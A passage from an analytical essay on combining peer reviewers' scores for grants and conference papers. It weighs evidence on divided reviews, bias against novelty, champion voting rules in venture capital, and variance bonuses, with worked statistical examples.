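A sample of rejected papers is also shaped by selection, but in the opposite direction from a sample of funded grants. The data from Jung and colleagues suggest that ICLR's area chairs already accept some low-scoring papers with divided reviews. If the chairs chose well, the most promising papers with a lone supporter were accepted and are therefore missing from Wang's sample. Wang's results therefore bear on whether lone supporters should have more influence than ICLR already gives them. An agency that funds strictly in order of score makes no such exceptions, so it might gain more by giving lone supporters some influence.

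The results may also not carry over to grants because the mean score may be a much weaker guide to proposals, which have no results for reviewers to examine. Wang cites a study of 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. In comparisons between a grant that had produced a paper in the top tenth for citations and one that had not, the more successful grant had the better score only 52 percent of the time. These were all funded grants, so the figure understates how well scores predict success across all applications. But it gives no reason to expect the mean to work as well for proposals as it did for ICLR papers.

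Wang also had to infer from reviewers' scores where they would have used a golden ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket might draw on knowledge that the scores don't reflect, such as having seen a similar idea work elsewhere.

### Other studies of the same conference

Two earlier studies of ICLR reported that papers with divided reviews do better. In *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021) grouped papers from 2017 to 2019 by the variance of their scores and found that groups with higher variance had more citations on average. (Their first author is a different Wang.) They combined accepted and rejected papers and did not adjust for the mean score, so a link between variance and the mean could have produced the pattern. They also counted all citations up to January 2020, so the 2017 papers had two more years to collect them than the 2019 papers.

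Xie, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Are reviewer scores consistent with citations?*, also found that papers with more inconsistent reviews tended to receive more citations. According to Wang, this held even in a model restricted to rejected papers, so acceptance alone can't explain it.

These findings conflict with Wang's less than they appear to, because Xie and colleagues asked whether citations rise with inconsistency across many papers, while Wang asked whether selecting papers by variance would fill a limited number of places with good ones. A weak association can be real and still be a poor basis for selection. Wang's own estimates for variance also tend to be positive. At the 10 percent budget, selecting by variance outperformed the lottery by 3.58 points when Wang counted citations over three years, and by 2.32 points over two years with the 2020 conference included. Both intervals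 lie just above zero. The studies suggest that ICLR papers with divided reviews may get slightly more citations than others, but that a conference with extra places would do better to fill them by mean score. They don't support the idea that a lone enthusiastic reviewer is especially likely to be right.

Citations may be the wrong measure for unconventional work, since a paper can be cited often without changing what anyone does. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* uses an index of disruption, which is high when the work that follows a paper differs from the work the paper built on. By this measure, 1.1 percent of rejected ICLR papers reached the top 1 percent, compared with 0.8 percent of accepted ones. Chance could explain a difference that small, but the conference does reject some papers that score very high on the index.

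Reviewers had not necessarily been divided about those papers. The study labels 1,119 papers "recognition-misaligned" and reports that they rank 59 percentile points higher for disruption than for reviewers' scores. Much of that gap follows from the definition, because a paper got the label only if it was in the top tenth for disruption and had either a low mean score or very divided scores. The study also suggests giving dissenting reviews more weight when a paper connects separate topics, because reviewers seem to underrate such papers. But underrating means low scores, not disagreement, and among accepted papers the study found almost no relationship between variance in scores and disruption.

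That result is weak evidence against a relationship with disagreement, because the index ranks individual papers so unreliably that it could easily hide a real one. Two versions of the calculation with the same main settings produced almost unrelated rankings. The index also places a prize-winning 2021 paper on generative models, which many researchers regard as having shaped its field, at only the 26th percentile.

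### What would a test of breakthroughs need?

The average citation percentile changes little when a selection rule finds more breakthroughs. If a rule doubled a paper's chance of reaching the top 1 percent for citations, from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, one more paper in every hundred would move from around the middle of the ranking to the top. That would raise the average by about half a point. Even at the largest budget, Wang's estimate for lone support is uncertain by more than two points in either direction, so the study would probably not detect the difference if lone supporters found twice as many breakthroughs as a lottery would. Wang acknowledges that the results do not settle what happens at the very top of the citation ranking.

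Counting the papers that reach the top 1 percent would be a more direct test, but it requires a large sample. Researchers would need outcomes for about 1,000 papers chosen by the rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 percent, the share expected under a lottery, to 2 percent. At Wang's largest budget, the lone-support rule has about 455. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent in the share of papers reaching the top tenth would require only about 320, so researchers could already test for that with Wang's public data.

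Grants are harder to study because someone has to pay for a rejected project before it can succeed or fail. This has happened on a large scale at least once, when stimulus money let NIH fund proposals that its normal budget would not have covered. Park and coauthors compared the two groups, as Matt Clancy describes in *What does peer review know?* A normally funded proposal had a 7 percent chance of producing a paper among the most cited 5 percent of all the resulting papers, and a stimulus-funded proposal had a 4 percent chance. The scores helped predict which proposals would produce highly cited work, but many proposals below the usual funding line produced it too. If NIH released individual reviewers' scores, researchers could use the same comparison to check whether proposals that divided their reviewers succeeded more often than others with the same mean score.

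The follow-up would have to be longer than Wang's two or three years, because highly novel papers tend to collect citations slowly. But a longer window excludes recent papers, which is partly why Ibrahim and colleagues could calculate a five-year disruption index for only 15 percent of the borderline ICLR papers they studied. Rejected papers can also be hard to trace. The catalyst study found no later record of 71 percent of the submissions it counted as rejected. Wang, who left out withdrawn papers and searched more databases, found citation data for 70 percent of rejections.

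A good test would also record why reviewers disagreed. Barnett and colleagues point out that a dispute about methods may mean that a study won't work, whereas in a dispute about the value of its goals, one reviewer may be right that it would have a large impact. If disputes about methods predict failure and disputes about goals predict success, the two effects could cancel out in a study that measures only the spread of scores. Funders could test this by asking reviewers to score methods and goals separately, keeping the scores for both funded and rejected proposals, and checking years later which kind of disagreement preceded the successes.

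## Is caution toward unconventional ideas statistically rational?

A funder who trusts a score of 7 less for an unconventional proposal than for a conventional one may only be allowing for noise. Scores are unreliable, so the best estimate of a proposal's quality depends partly on how similar proposals tend to turn out. But the same reasoning can favor unconventional work, depending on how good it is on average, how much its quality varies and how accurately reviewers can judge it.

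### Pulling a score toward its group

Here, a project's true quality means the value it would produce if funded, expressed on the same scale as the scores. This is a stricter standard than the average opinion of all qualified reviewers, because they could all make the same mistake.

Suppose true quality in a group of proposals has an average of m and a variance of V. Each proposal's mean score equals its true quality plus an error, which averages zero, is unrelated to quality and has a variance of E. A very high score probably owes something to a lucky error, so the funder should move it part of the way back toward the group average. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

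estimate = m + w × (score − m)

A weight w of 1 takes the score at face value, and a weight of 0 ignores it. The estimate misses the true quality by (1 − w) × (quality − m) − w × error. Because quality and error are unrelated, the average squared miss is

(1 − w)²V + w²E

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where (1 − w)V = wE, which gives

w = V / (V + E)

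This weight has the same form as the reliability of a score. For the average of three reviewers' scores, most reliability estimates imply a weight of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, or less if the reviewers share mistakes.

The table applies the formula to a proposal with a score of 7. The numbers are invented.

| Group of proposals | Average quality | Variance of quality | Error variance | Weight | Estimate for a score of 7 | Score needed for an estimate of 6 |
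|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Unconventional, worse on average | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Worse on average, more varied | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Worse on average, more varied, harder to judge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 8 |

If unconventional work is a point worse on average and otherwise the same, caution is right and requires no prejudice. If unconventional work also varies more in quality, a high score is more likely to reflect real merit, and caution is a mistake for scores above about 5.7. The same facts could therefore justify favoring unconventional proposals near a high funding line and avoiding them near a low one. If reviewers also make larger errors about unconventional work, caution can be right again, which in this example happens when the error variance exceeds 2.

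A funder can easily apply this reasoning twice. A reviewer who thinks "interesting, but these things rarely work" and lowers a 7 to a 5.5 has already shrunk the score. If the funder then discounts the proposal for being unconventional, it shrinks the score again for the same reason.

The group average also has to come from results, not from past scores. Suppose unconventional work averages 5 in quality, but reviewers always score it a point too low, so it appears to average 4. A proposal that gets a 7 would have received an 8 from fair reviewers, and the best estimate of its quality is 6.5. A funder who relies on past scores will estimate 5.5, mistaking the reviewers' bias for evidence of low quality.

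### How does novel work turn out?

Before the ERC study, the same team looked at what happens to novel papers after publication. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed 1,056,936 papers from 2001, across all disciplines, for 14 years. As in the ERC study, they measured novelty by new combinations of cited journals and called the top 1 percent of papers in each field highly novel. Only 11 percent of papers made any new combination.

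Highly novel papers had citation counts that were 15 percent more dispersed than those of papers with no new combination, and their odds of being among the top 1 percent most cited were 40 percent higher. That would raise a chance of 1 in 100 to about 1.4 in 100. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) describes the same research as showing that novel papers are nearly twice as likely to reach the top 1 percent after 15 years, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. It also reports that novel papers had more citations on average but a higher chance of getting few or none.

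These results don't support the assumption that unconventional work is worse on average. The typical novel paper could still do worse, because a few big successes can raise an average. More importantly, the results cover only published papers, while funders also pay for projects that never produce one. Franzoni and colleagues cite a 2015 study of chemical research by Foster and others, in which papers on previously unexplored chemical relationships received 52 percent more citations than papers repeating known ones. But the bolder research was more likely to fail. With that citation advantage, a bold project has a higher expected citation count than a safe one only if it is at least 66 percent as likely to yield a paper.

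The extra variation may also be too small to make up for a lower average. The team explains in a VoxEU column that it used a model that estimates the mean and the dispersion of citations separately. In such a model, 15 percent more dispersion means roughly 15 percent more variance at the same mean, at least for well-cited papers. Raising the variance of quality from 1 to 1.15 in the example increases the estimate for unconventional work only from 5.5 to 5.6. The variance would have to double to offset an average that is one point lower. Citations are far more skewed than review scores, so this conversion is rough, but it suggests that the estimate for a single project depends mostly on how often unconventional projects fail, and nobody has good figures on that.

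Novel papers also took longer to be recognized. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited for the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year onward. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. A funder that judges past projects by two or three years of citations will therefore underestimate novel work. Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields but not necessarily in their own, so a panel drawn from one discipline may see the least impressive part of these papers' record.

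More recent studies suggest that citations depend on the kind of novelty, so a single average for all novel papers is too broad. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) distinguishes papers on fast-moving topics from papers that are far from other work. Among papers close to existing work, 29 percent of those on fast-moving topics became highly cited, compared with about 18 percent of those in areas that were settling down. Distance from other work added only 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) covers 15,322 papers in *Nature Communications* and finds that papers with only new results were cited more than papers that combined new theory, methods and results.

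*Triadic Novelty* (2025) found no clear relationship between whether a paper introduces a new topic and how often it is cited over five years. It suggests that such papers gain citations when others take up the topic, but the estimate is compatible with no effect, and five years may be too short. A funder that shrank its ratings of all unusual proposals toward the same average would probably be too generous to fashionable topics and too harsh on topics few others work on.

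### One project or many?

Even a correct estimate of a project's quality may be the wrong basis for choosing it, because the estimate omits how uncertain that quality still is. The variance in quality that remains after the score is known is w × E. In the example, this is 0.5 for a conventional proposal and 2 for an unconventional one, where unconventional proposals are assumed to be worse on average, more varied in quality and harder to judge.

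If quality and errors follow normal distributions, the conventional proposal with a score of 7 has about a 0.2 percent chance of a true quality above 8. The unconventional one has about a 4 percent chance, even though its estimated quality is half a point lower. It also has a 14 percent chance of a true quality below 4, compared with 0.2 percent for the conventional proposal. The funder should choose the unconventional proposal if a failure costs no more than the grant and an outstanding success is worth hundreds of ordinary ones, but the conventional proposal if value rises steadily with quality.

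Whether caution is rational also depends on the number of projects. Suppose a safe project always produces 3 units of value, while a risky one has a one in ten chance of producing 50 and otherwise produces nothing, for an average of 5. A scientist who can do only one project may sensibly pick the safe one. An agency that funds 100 independent risky projects can expect 500 units, and has only about a 6 percent chance of getting less than the 300 that 100 safe projects would produce.

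That protection disappears if all 100 projects depend on the same unproven method, since they could fail together. Some failures also do harm, as when a trial injures patients. And risk doesn't guarantee a large reward, nor is it always needed for one. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that the Human Genome Project had a very high chance of success as well as a very high expected value.

Franzoni and colleagues suspect that funders are too cautious partly because they judge proposals one at a time. This does no harm if reviewers score each proposal by its expected value, but it leads to too much caution if they treat each one as the agency's only bet.

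Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, argue that the single overall score makes this worse, because a 5 could mean a sure but modest result or a small chance of a brilliant one. They would have reviewers estimate a project's value if it succeeds and its probability of success, then multiply the two by formula. A project worth 90 with a 20 percent chance would score 18, and one worth 20 with an 80 percent chance would score 16. Their formula also includes secondary findings, but it adds an extra term for cases in which both outcomes occur, which counts those cases twice if the probabilities are each outcome's overall chance.

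Stephan and Franzoni also blame the weight that reviewers put on feasibility. At one NIH institute, the saying about protein-structure proposals was "No crystal, no grant." Asking for preliminary results is statistically sensible because they make a proposal easier to judge. In the example, reducing the error variance from 4 to 1 raises the estimate from 5.5 to 6.4. But applicants usually need money to get preliminary results, and those with unconventional ideas may have trouble raising it.

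Franzoni and colleagues describe a 2007 NIH application by Katalin Karikó, whose research on messenger RNA helped make two COVID-19 vaccines possible. Reviewers placed it in the lower half, so the panel never discussed it. Two reviewers called the work novel, but a third complained of a relative lack of novelty, and reviewers wanted more preliminary data. They may have been right on the evidence they had, since the proposal was about treating strokes, not vaccines. The case shows that panels can turn away a scientist with an important idea, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because similar proposals that would have failed don't become famous.

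### Caution for other reasons

Reviewers and officials may avoid risk even when the expected value favors it. A reviewer who champions a project that fails can look foolish, while one who rejects a future breakthrough will rarely be found out, because the project may never happen. Agencies also have to justify their budgets to politicians, often before anyone can tell whether novel work has succeeded. Franzoni and colleagues compare cautious panels to insurance agents because the panels worry that researchers will end up with nothing to show.

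These explanations are plausible, but Franzoni and colleagues knew of no research that tested them directly. They do cite one suggestive case. From 1990 to 2006, a National Science Foundation program let staff fund high-risk proposals without outside review, and staff spent only a small percentage of the money available. Averaging can't explain this, because no panel rated the proposals. The staff may have feared failure or had no reason to do the extra work.

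Caution can also arise because reviewers judge a plan before anyone knows the result. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) models scientists who value an experiment by how much it will change beliefs. In the paper's example, an experiment could settle whether life exists on Mars. Seventy percent of the field is nearly certain it doesn't, and the rest are nearly certain it does. The result is worth 1 to anyone it surprises and 0 to everyone else.

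A scientist who believes in Martian life expects to surprise 70 percent of colleagues, so an experiment to test for it looks worth 0.7 once the result is published. But to get a grant, the scientist has to persuade reviewers with their own beliefs. If reviewers consider only what they themselves would learn, each expects to learn nothing and values the proposal at 0. If they consider what the whole field would learn, the majority values it at 0.3 and the minority at 0.7, for an average of 0.42.

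In that last case, reviewers' scores are divided because the question is contested. Their average is the correct expected value only if the minority, which is 30 percent of the reviewers, has a 30 percent chance of being right. If the minority's chance is 50 percent, the experiment is worth 0.5, and averaging undervalues it.

In the general model, scientists who want to publish prefer questions on which they are confident and their colleagues mostly, but not completely, disagree. They can choose experiments based on their own beliefs because a surprising result will persuade their colleagues. Scientists who want a grant have to propose experiments that look informative to people who don't share those beliefs. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that proposals will inevitably be more cautious than the results in prestigious journals. They don't say whether that is good or bad for science, and their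 argument applies best to questions of similar importance. The argument may help explain why novel work seems to fare better with journals than with grant reviewers.

Scientists say that funding affects what they propose. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of researchers who received rapid COVID-19 grants from Fast Grants, a private program. Of those surveyed, 78 percent said they would change their research "a lot" if they had steady, unrestricted funding at their current level, and 44 percent said they would then pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

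Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that encouraging bold research conflicts with keeping researchers working hard, because a funder can observe neither risk nor effort directly. When a project produces nothing, the funder can't tell whether a bold idea failed or the researchers didn't work hard enough. Paying only for success encourages effort, but it also makes safe projects more attractive.

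### Comparing projects with equal scores

A funder can test whether its caution is excessive by comparing the outcomes of unconventional and conventional projects that received the same mean score. If the unconventional projects do better, the funder should accept lower scores from unconventional proposals. If they do worse, it should require higher scores, and if both do equally well, it should require the same score from both.

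The test shows how a funder should use the scores but not what reviewers were thinking. If unconventional work is worse on average, it can do worse than conventional work with the same score even when every reviewer is fair, because the scores haven't been shrunk toward each group's average. If reviewers give unconventional proposals lower scores but conventional and unconventional proposals do equally well at each score, the lower scores were justified.

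Existing studies do not quite make this comparison. Banal-Estañol and others, cited by Franzoni and colleagues, studied a British funder and found that teams with interdisciplinary members were less likely to win grants but more successful afterward if they did. One would expect this result if panels held those teams to a higher standard, but an average over all winners doesn't show how the borderline ones performed.

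Azoulay and Greenblatt's comparison of renewed NIH grants has the same weakness. Grants with the most disruptive papers had about 2.1 times as many patent citations as those in the middle of the range, or 1.5 times after adjusting for the grant's output. But the team measured risk and patent citations from the same papers, so one very influential paper could raise both. Riskier grants also generally did better in the following grant period, though the team considers this evidence less convincing.

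NIH could run the proper test itself, because the test requires only average scores. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect confidentiality, but its employees can see the average scores of funded and unfunded applications. The test should cover only scores at which nearly every proposal won funding, because projects funded despite worse scores are hand-picked. It should follow projects for about a decade, count those that produced no papers as failures instead of dropping them, and report both average results and the share of exceptional successes.

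## Which way of combining scores is best when a few projects produce most of the value?

The best formula for combining scores depends as much on what each reviewer knows as on how the payoffs are distributed. When payoffs are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects produce most of the total value, a funder might do better to look for proposals that at least one reviewer rates very highly, even if others don't, than for those that all reviewers rate fairly well. Averaging seems a poor way to find proposals with one very high rating.

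Suppose a funder can afford only one of two proposals. Three reviewers score proposal A 7, 7 and 7, and proposal B 9, 5 and 4.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | A |
| Median | 7 | 5 | A |
| Highest score | 7 | 9 | B |
| Mean plus half the standard deviation | 7 | 7.3 | B |
| Mean plus a tenth of the variance | 7 | 6.7 | A |

The last two rules are variance bonuses, which add credit to the mean score when reviewers disagree. With n − 1 as the divisor, B's scores have a variance of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.65. B wins if the bonus exceeds 0.38 standard deviations, so whoever sets the bonus's weight effectively chooses the winner.

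The median protects a proposal from one hostile or careless reviewer, but it also gives no extra weight to a lone supporter's enthusiasm, since B's median would still be 5 if its 9 were a 6. Ranking by the highest score has the opposite fault, because scores of 9, 1 and 1 would rank the same as 9, 9 and 9.

To choose between these rules, a funder has to know why a reviewer gave B a 9. That reviewer may be the only one who understands the method, or the most generous of three who know equally little about it.

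### When each reviewer sees a different part

Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, give the best theoretical case for relying on one supporter. They studied venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies and whose partners usually vote on each investment. In their model, a company's value is the sum of separate characteristics, such as its technology, the demand for its product and the quality of its managers:

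V = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M

The characteristics are independent and each averages zero. Each of the firm's N partners knows one of them exactly and nothing specific about the others. Investing costs I, which is more than the average company is worth, so the firm should invest only if its partners learn something good. It invests when at least k partners vote yes. A champion rule sets k at 1, and unanimity sets it at N.

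A partner who thinks carefully will ask when their vote matters. Under a champion rule, a yes changes the outcome only if everyone else has voted no. The partner should therefore vote yes only for a strength large enough to cover the cost and also make up for the weaknesses that the others have presumably seen. Under unanimity, a vote matters only if everyone else has voted yes, so a partner can accept a mediocre characteristic. In general, partners vote yes above a cutoff c that satisfies

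c + (k − 1) × E[θ | θ ≥ c] + (N − k) × E[θ | θ ≤ c] = I

The left side is the company's expected value when one partner's characteristic equals the cutoff, k − 1 others have voted yes, and the rest have voted no.

The best k depends on how companies become outstanding. Suppose the value of each characteristic follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is x to the power −1.7. A given characteristic will then exceed 100 in about one company in 2,500, while two given characteristics will both exceed 50 in only about one in 600,000. Most companies worth over 100 will therefore have one extraordinary strength and few others. A single partner will see that strength, and the other partners may well vote no.

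The comparison reverses with a normal distribution, which has thin tails. About one company in a billion has a characteristic six standard deviations above average, while about one in 550,000 has two characteristics that are each three standard deviations above average. An outstanding company is then good in several ways, so several partners will notice.

Malenko and colleagues prove that with heavy tails, a champion rule is less likely than any other voting rule to reject an extremely valuable company. But it misses companies that are fairly good at everything, so it is the best rule only if enough of the total value comes from the extremely valuable ones.

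Their numerical example has five partners and twenty characteristics, so the partners together see at most a quarter of what matters. The characteristics have the heavy-tailed distribution described above, half of all companies fail whatever their merits, and the champion rule accepts 1 percent of companies. The chance that a single investment returns at least ten times its cost is 3.2 percent under the champion rule, 0.9 percent under majority voting and 0.65 percent under unanimity. For a firm that makes 25 investments, the chance of at least one such return is 55.7 percent under the champion rule, 20.2 percent under majority voting and 15 percent under unanimity.

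The gap would probably be smaller in practice. Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independent characteristics exaggerates the gap. They also assume that partners judge their own characteristic without error, but real reviewers make errors.

More importantly for funders, the example compares voting rules with one another, not with averaging. If partners honestly reported everything they knew, the firm could add up their reports, and no voting rule could do better. Adding and averaging produce the same ranking, so in this model averaging honest, unlimited scores is the best rule, even with heavy tails.

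Averaging fails when the scale is too limited to show how large a strength is. Suppose one project's three characteristics are worth 100, 0 and 0, and another's are worth 10, 10 and 10. On a scale where a 5 means zero and a 9 means 10 or more, the first project gets 9, 5 and 5 and the second gets three 9s. The second has the higher mean, although the first is worth more than three times as much. Ranking by highest score doesn't help, because both projects have a 9. Letting reviewers report an estimated value would solve this problem better than a champion rule.

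But reviewers may not report honestly. Malenko and colleagues show that when partners care more about the characteristic they know than about the others, they exaggerate, and their reports are informative only as rough categories such as yes and no. If that bias is strong enough, partners push pet projects, and the champion rule works less well than one that requires more votes. A champion rule therefore suits a committee whose members would exaggerate if asked for numbers but still broadly want the same thing.

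Under the same model, a committee should let a single objection stop a project that could do enormous harm, if one serious flaw would usually be the cause. A funder might sensibly use a champion rule for laboratory chemistry and require unanimity for experiments on dangerous viruses.

### What venture capital firms do

Malenko and colleagues also asked 55 of the largest US venture firms how they vote, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest a company receives, 60 percent let a single partner approve a deal whatever the others think. Another 30 percent let one partner approve it unless somebody vetoes it. For the next stage, the share using a champion rule falls to 20 percent, and it is lower still for mature startups. Most of these firms invest at every stage, so the difference reflects firms changing their own rule as companies mature.

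Returns follow the pattern the model requires. In data on 8,603 funding rounds, at least three-quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, but the top 1 percent returned at least about 125 times the investment. The top 1 percent of the latest rounds returned at least about 20 times.

However, the survey shows what firms do, not whether it improves their returns. Returns are also only indirect evidence of what partners know when they vote. Later investments tend to be larger, so firms may simply want more people to agree before they risk more money.

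The *Journal of Finance* accepted a later version of the paper, *Catching outliers*, in July 2024. This version keeps the conclusion that a champion rule is best when project values are sufficiently heavy-tailed and that more consensus is better otherwise. Firms told the researchers they use the rule to "catch outliers". The percentages given here for the survey and the numerical example are from the 2020 version.

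A champion rule can also change how people vote. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke describe how the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson decided that one yes would be enough, because promising companies were failing to get enough votes. Its partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the rule didn't have the effect the firm wanted. Piezunka and Schilke found the same tendency in an experiment in which participants played venture partners.

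This caution may be reasonable, because Malenko and colleagues' model predicts that sensible partners will raise their standards when one vote is enough. But it means a funder can't predict the effects of a champion rule by applying it to old scores, because reviewers gave those scores knowing that a 9 would be averaged with the others.

### When reviewers estimate the same thing

Grant reviewers usually read the whole proposal and score its overall merit. Suppose they are all estimating the same quantity, q, and their scores differ only because of independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size. Then the mean contains all the information about q in the scores.

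To see why, call the scores x₁ to xₙ, their mean m and the standard deviation of the errors σ. The probability of getting these scores from a proposal of quality q is proportional to

exp(−Σ(xᵢ − q)² / 2σ²)

and the sum of squares splits into two parts:

Σ(xᵢ − q)² = Σ(xᵢ − m)² + n(m − q)²

The first part measures how much the reviewers disagree, and it does not contain q. Disagreement therefore changes the probability of the scores by the same factor for every possible quality, so it shouldn't change the funder's estimate.

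In this situation, B's 9 is probably a lucky error. Suppose true quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and individual scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. Shrinking each proposal's average score toward 5 to account for these errors gives a best estimate of 6.1 for A and 5.6 for B. The chance that true quality exceeds 8 is about 0.23 percent for A and 0.01 percent for B, so A is about 22 times as likely to be exceptional, even though somebody loves B and everyone merely likes A.

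A is still the better choice here if payoffs are heavy-tailed, because it is more likely than B to exceed any given level of quality. This is true even if projects below 8 are worthless and those above 8 are extremely valuable.

A funder that ranks proposals by their highest score will select mostly for reviewer error. With three reviewers, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true quality, or 1.3 points in this example. Subtracting 1.3 from every proposal's highest score would remove the average overestimate but not the extra random error. The rule also wastes most of the information from the other reviewers. Even after the subtraction, the highest of three scores is about as accurate as an average from 1.8 reviewers, and the highest of ten is about as accurate as an average from three.

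With three reviewers and normally distributed errors, the median score is about as accurate as the mean score from 2.2 reviewers. The median can be more accurate than the mean when errors are not normal, for instance if reviewers occasionally misread a proposal completely.

A funder should therefore use a champion rule only if payoffs are heavy-tailed and reviewers know different things. If reviewers have much the same information and their scores differ by chance, the funder should use the mean, however heavy-tailed the payoffs are.

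Grant panels probably fall somewhere between these cases. NIH's assigned reviewers may have different expertise, but each gives an overall score. Among rejected conference papers, knowing that a paper had a lone supporter added no detectable information beyond its mean score, which fits reviewers sharing errors better than reviewers having different information.

A funder could ask reviewers which parts of a proposal they are qualified to judge. If B's 9 came from the only chemist on the panel and the proposal depends on a new chemical method, the funder has a reason to give that score extra weight. The same would be true if the chemist had given a 2. Differences in expertise justify weighting reviewers by what they know, but they favor the highest score only when payoffs come from rare, extraordinary strengths.

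Evidence from real investment scores is also mixed. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) analyzed more than 18,500 scores from an accelerator, a program that gives startups money and training for a share of ownership. It compared rules that require consensus with rules that require only one champion. Consensus was better on average at identifying good startups. Choosing by champion produced much more varied results, and Fitzgerald and Ray conclude that it may be better at finding extreme successes.

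They also found that judges who had the same gender, ethnicity or schooling as a founder scored that founder's startup 8 to 11 percent higher in the first round, when they worked alone. These judges' scores also predicted later performance less well than those of other judges. This is a reason to distrust a champion, because a rule based on the highest score would partly reward startups for having founders who resemble a judge. These preferences were much weaker when judges interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring.

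### Adding a bonus for disagreement

A variance bonus is a compromise because it rewards disagreement while still counting every score. Linton (2016), in *Improving the Peer review process*, proposed basing one on the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing stock options. An option gives its owner the right to buy a stock later at a fixed price. If the stock rises above that price, the owner can buy it for less than it is worth, and if it falls, the owner can decline to buy, so options on volatile stocks are worth more. Linton treats a proposal's mean score like the stock's price and the spread of its scores like the stock's volatility.

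In an article for Research Professional News, Linton illustrates the problem with a dispute in cancer research. Some researchers think tumors stimulate the growth of blood vessels, while others think tumors form their own substitute for the vessels. On a panel balanced between the two schools, each side will give the other's proposals low scores, so neither side's proposals will have a high enough mean score to win funding, even though the research could settle the question. Linton would treat the disagreement as a sign that the question is worth resolving.

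The comparison with options depends on the funder being able to stop after a pilot study. Suppose a cheap pilot reveals what a project is worth before the funder decides whether to pay 6 units for the full study. One project is certain to be worth 7, for a gain of 1. A riskier project is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3, for an average of 6. The funder would pay for the riskier project's full study only if it turned out to be worth 9, so its average gain is 1.5 and the funder should prefer it. If the funder had to pay the 6 units at the start, the riskier project's average gain would be zero.

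The result also depends on the price at which the funder can "buy". At a price of 7, the standard option-pricing formula gives 0.70 for an option on B and zero for an option on A, assuming one year to run, no interest and volatility equal to the standard deviation divided by the mean. At a price of 5, it gives 2 for A and 1.5 for B. Peer review has no clear equivalent of that price, so a funder would have to choose it, and the choice could decide which proposal wins.

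Linton also writes that large disagreements generally reflect fundamental differences in opinion. That is true of the cancer example, but small panels often disagree by chance. Stock volatility, by contrast, is real movement in the price.

A variance bonus can also come directly from the value of high scores. Suppose each extra point multiplies a project's value by r, and the funder's beliefs about a project's true score follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The project's expected value is then the same as that of a project whose true score is certain to be

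m + (ln r / 2) × v

A unit of variance is worth 0.35 points if each point doubles the value, and 0.1 points if each point adds 22 percent. Heavy-tailed payoffs support only this part of the argument for a bonus.

But v measures uncertainty about the true score, which can differ from disagreement among reviewers. If B's true score is equally likely to be 9, 5 or 4, because any of the three reviewers might be right, B is worth more than A once each point multiplies value by more than about 1.5. If the reviewers instead make independent errors about the same quantity, v is the same for both proposals and B should get no bonus.

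### How large a bonus do scientists want?

Carson and colleagues studied how much weight scientists would give to disagreement among reviewers. They had 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants rank projects in groups of four. Each project had the title and abstract of a real grant, thirty invented reviewer scores, and the average and standard deviation of those scores.

The mean mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33 percent, while raising the variance by one standard deviation added only 1.8 points. Carson and colleagues summarize this as a willingness to give up 0.1 points of mean score for one extra unit of variance. At that rate, B's variance adds 0.7 to its score, for a total of 6.7, which is still below A's 7.

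The real rate may be even lower. The 0.1 matches the ratio of two estimates (0.083 and 0.82) expressed in standard deviations, and converting them to points on the scale should give a different number. Two projects in the experiment had the same mean but variances of 3.3 and 9.5, and the scientists' preferences put them at the 44th and 63rd percentiles. Judging by the spacing of the other projects' means, that difference in percentile is worth about 0.3 points, or roughly 0.05 per unit of variance.

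Scientists whose research was closer to a project gave disagreement more weight. For those one standard deviation closer than average, the variance of the scores counted about 16 percent as much as the mean, compared with 10 percent for a typical participant and almost nothing for those one standard deviation further away. The pattern was clear only among people who said they always opened the abstracts, which suggests they were reacting to the research itself. Participants did not particularly favor projects whose scores split into two opposing groups.

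A separate group of 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop projects with more divided scores than those they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, disagreement made little difference to their choice. A variance bonus might therefore be hard to defend in years when budgets are cut.

Carson and colleagues then applied the scientists' preferences to scores from their own experiment, from the mock NIH review by Pier and colleagues, and from the two medical competitions that Lane and colleagues studied. On average across these four sets of scores, 4 to 6 percent of funding decisions changed when they used the whole sample's preferences. With the preferences of scientists closer to the subject, about 10 percent changed, and 20 percent changed in one set.

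Those changes could redirect billions of dollars a year, according to Carson and colleagues, but nobody knows whether the money would be better spent. The experiment measured what scientists prefer, and none of the projects had results to compare. Only about 9 percent of the scientists contacted took part, and showing them the standard deviation may have prompted them to use it.

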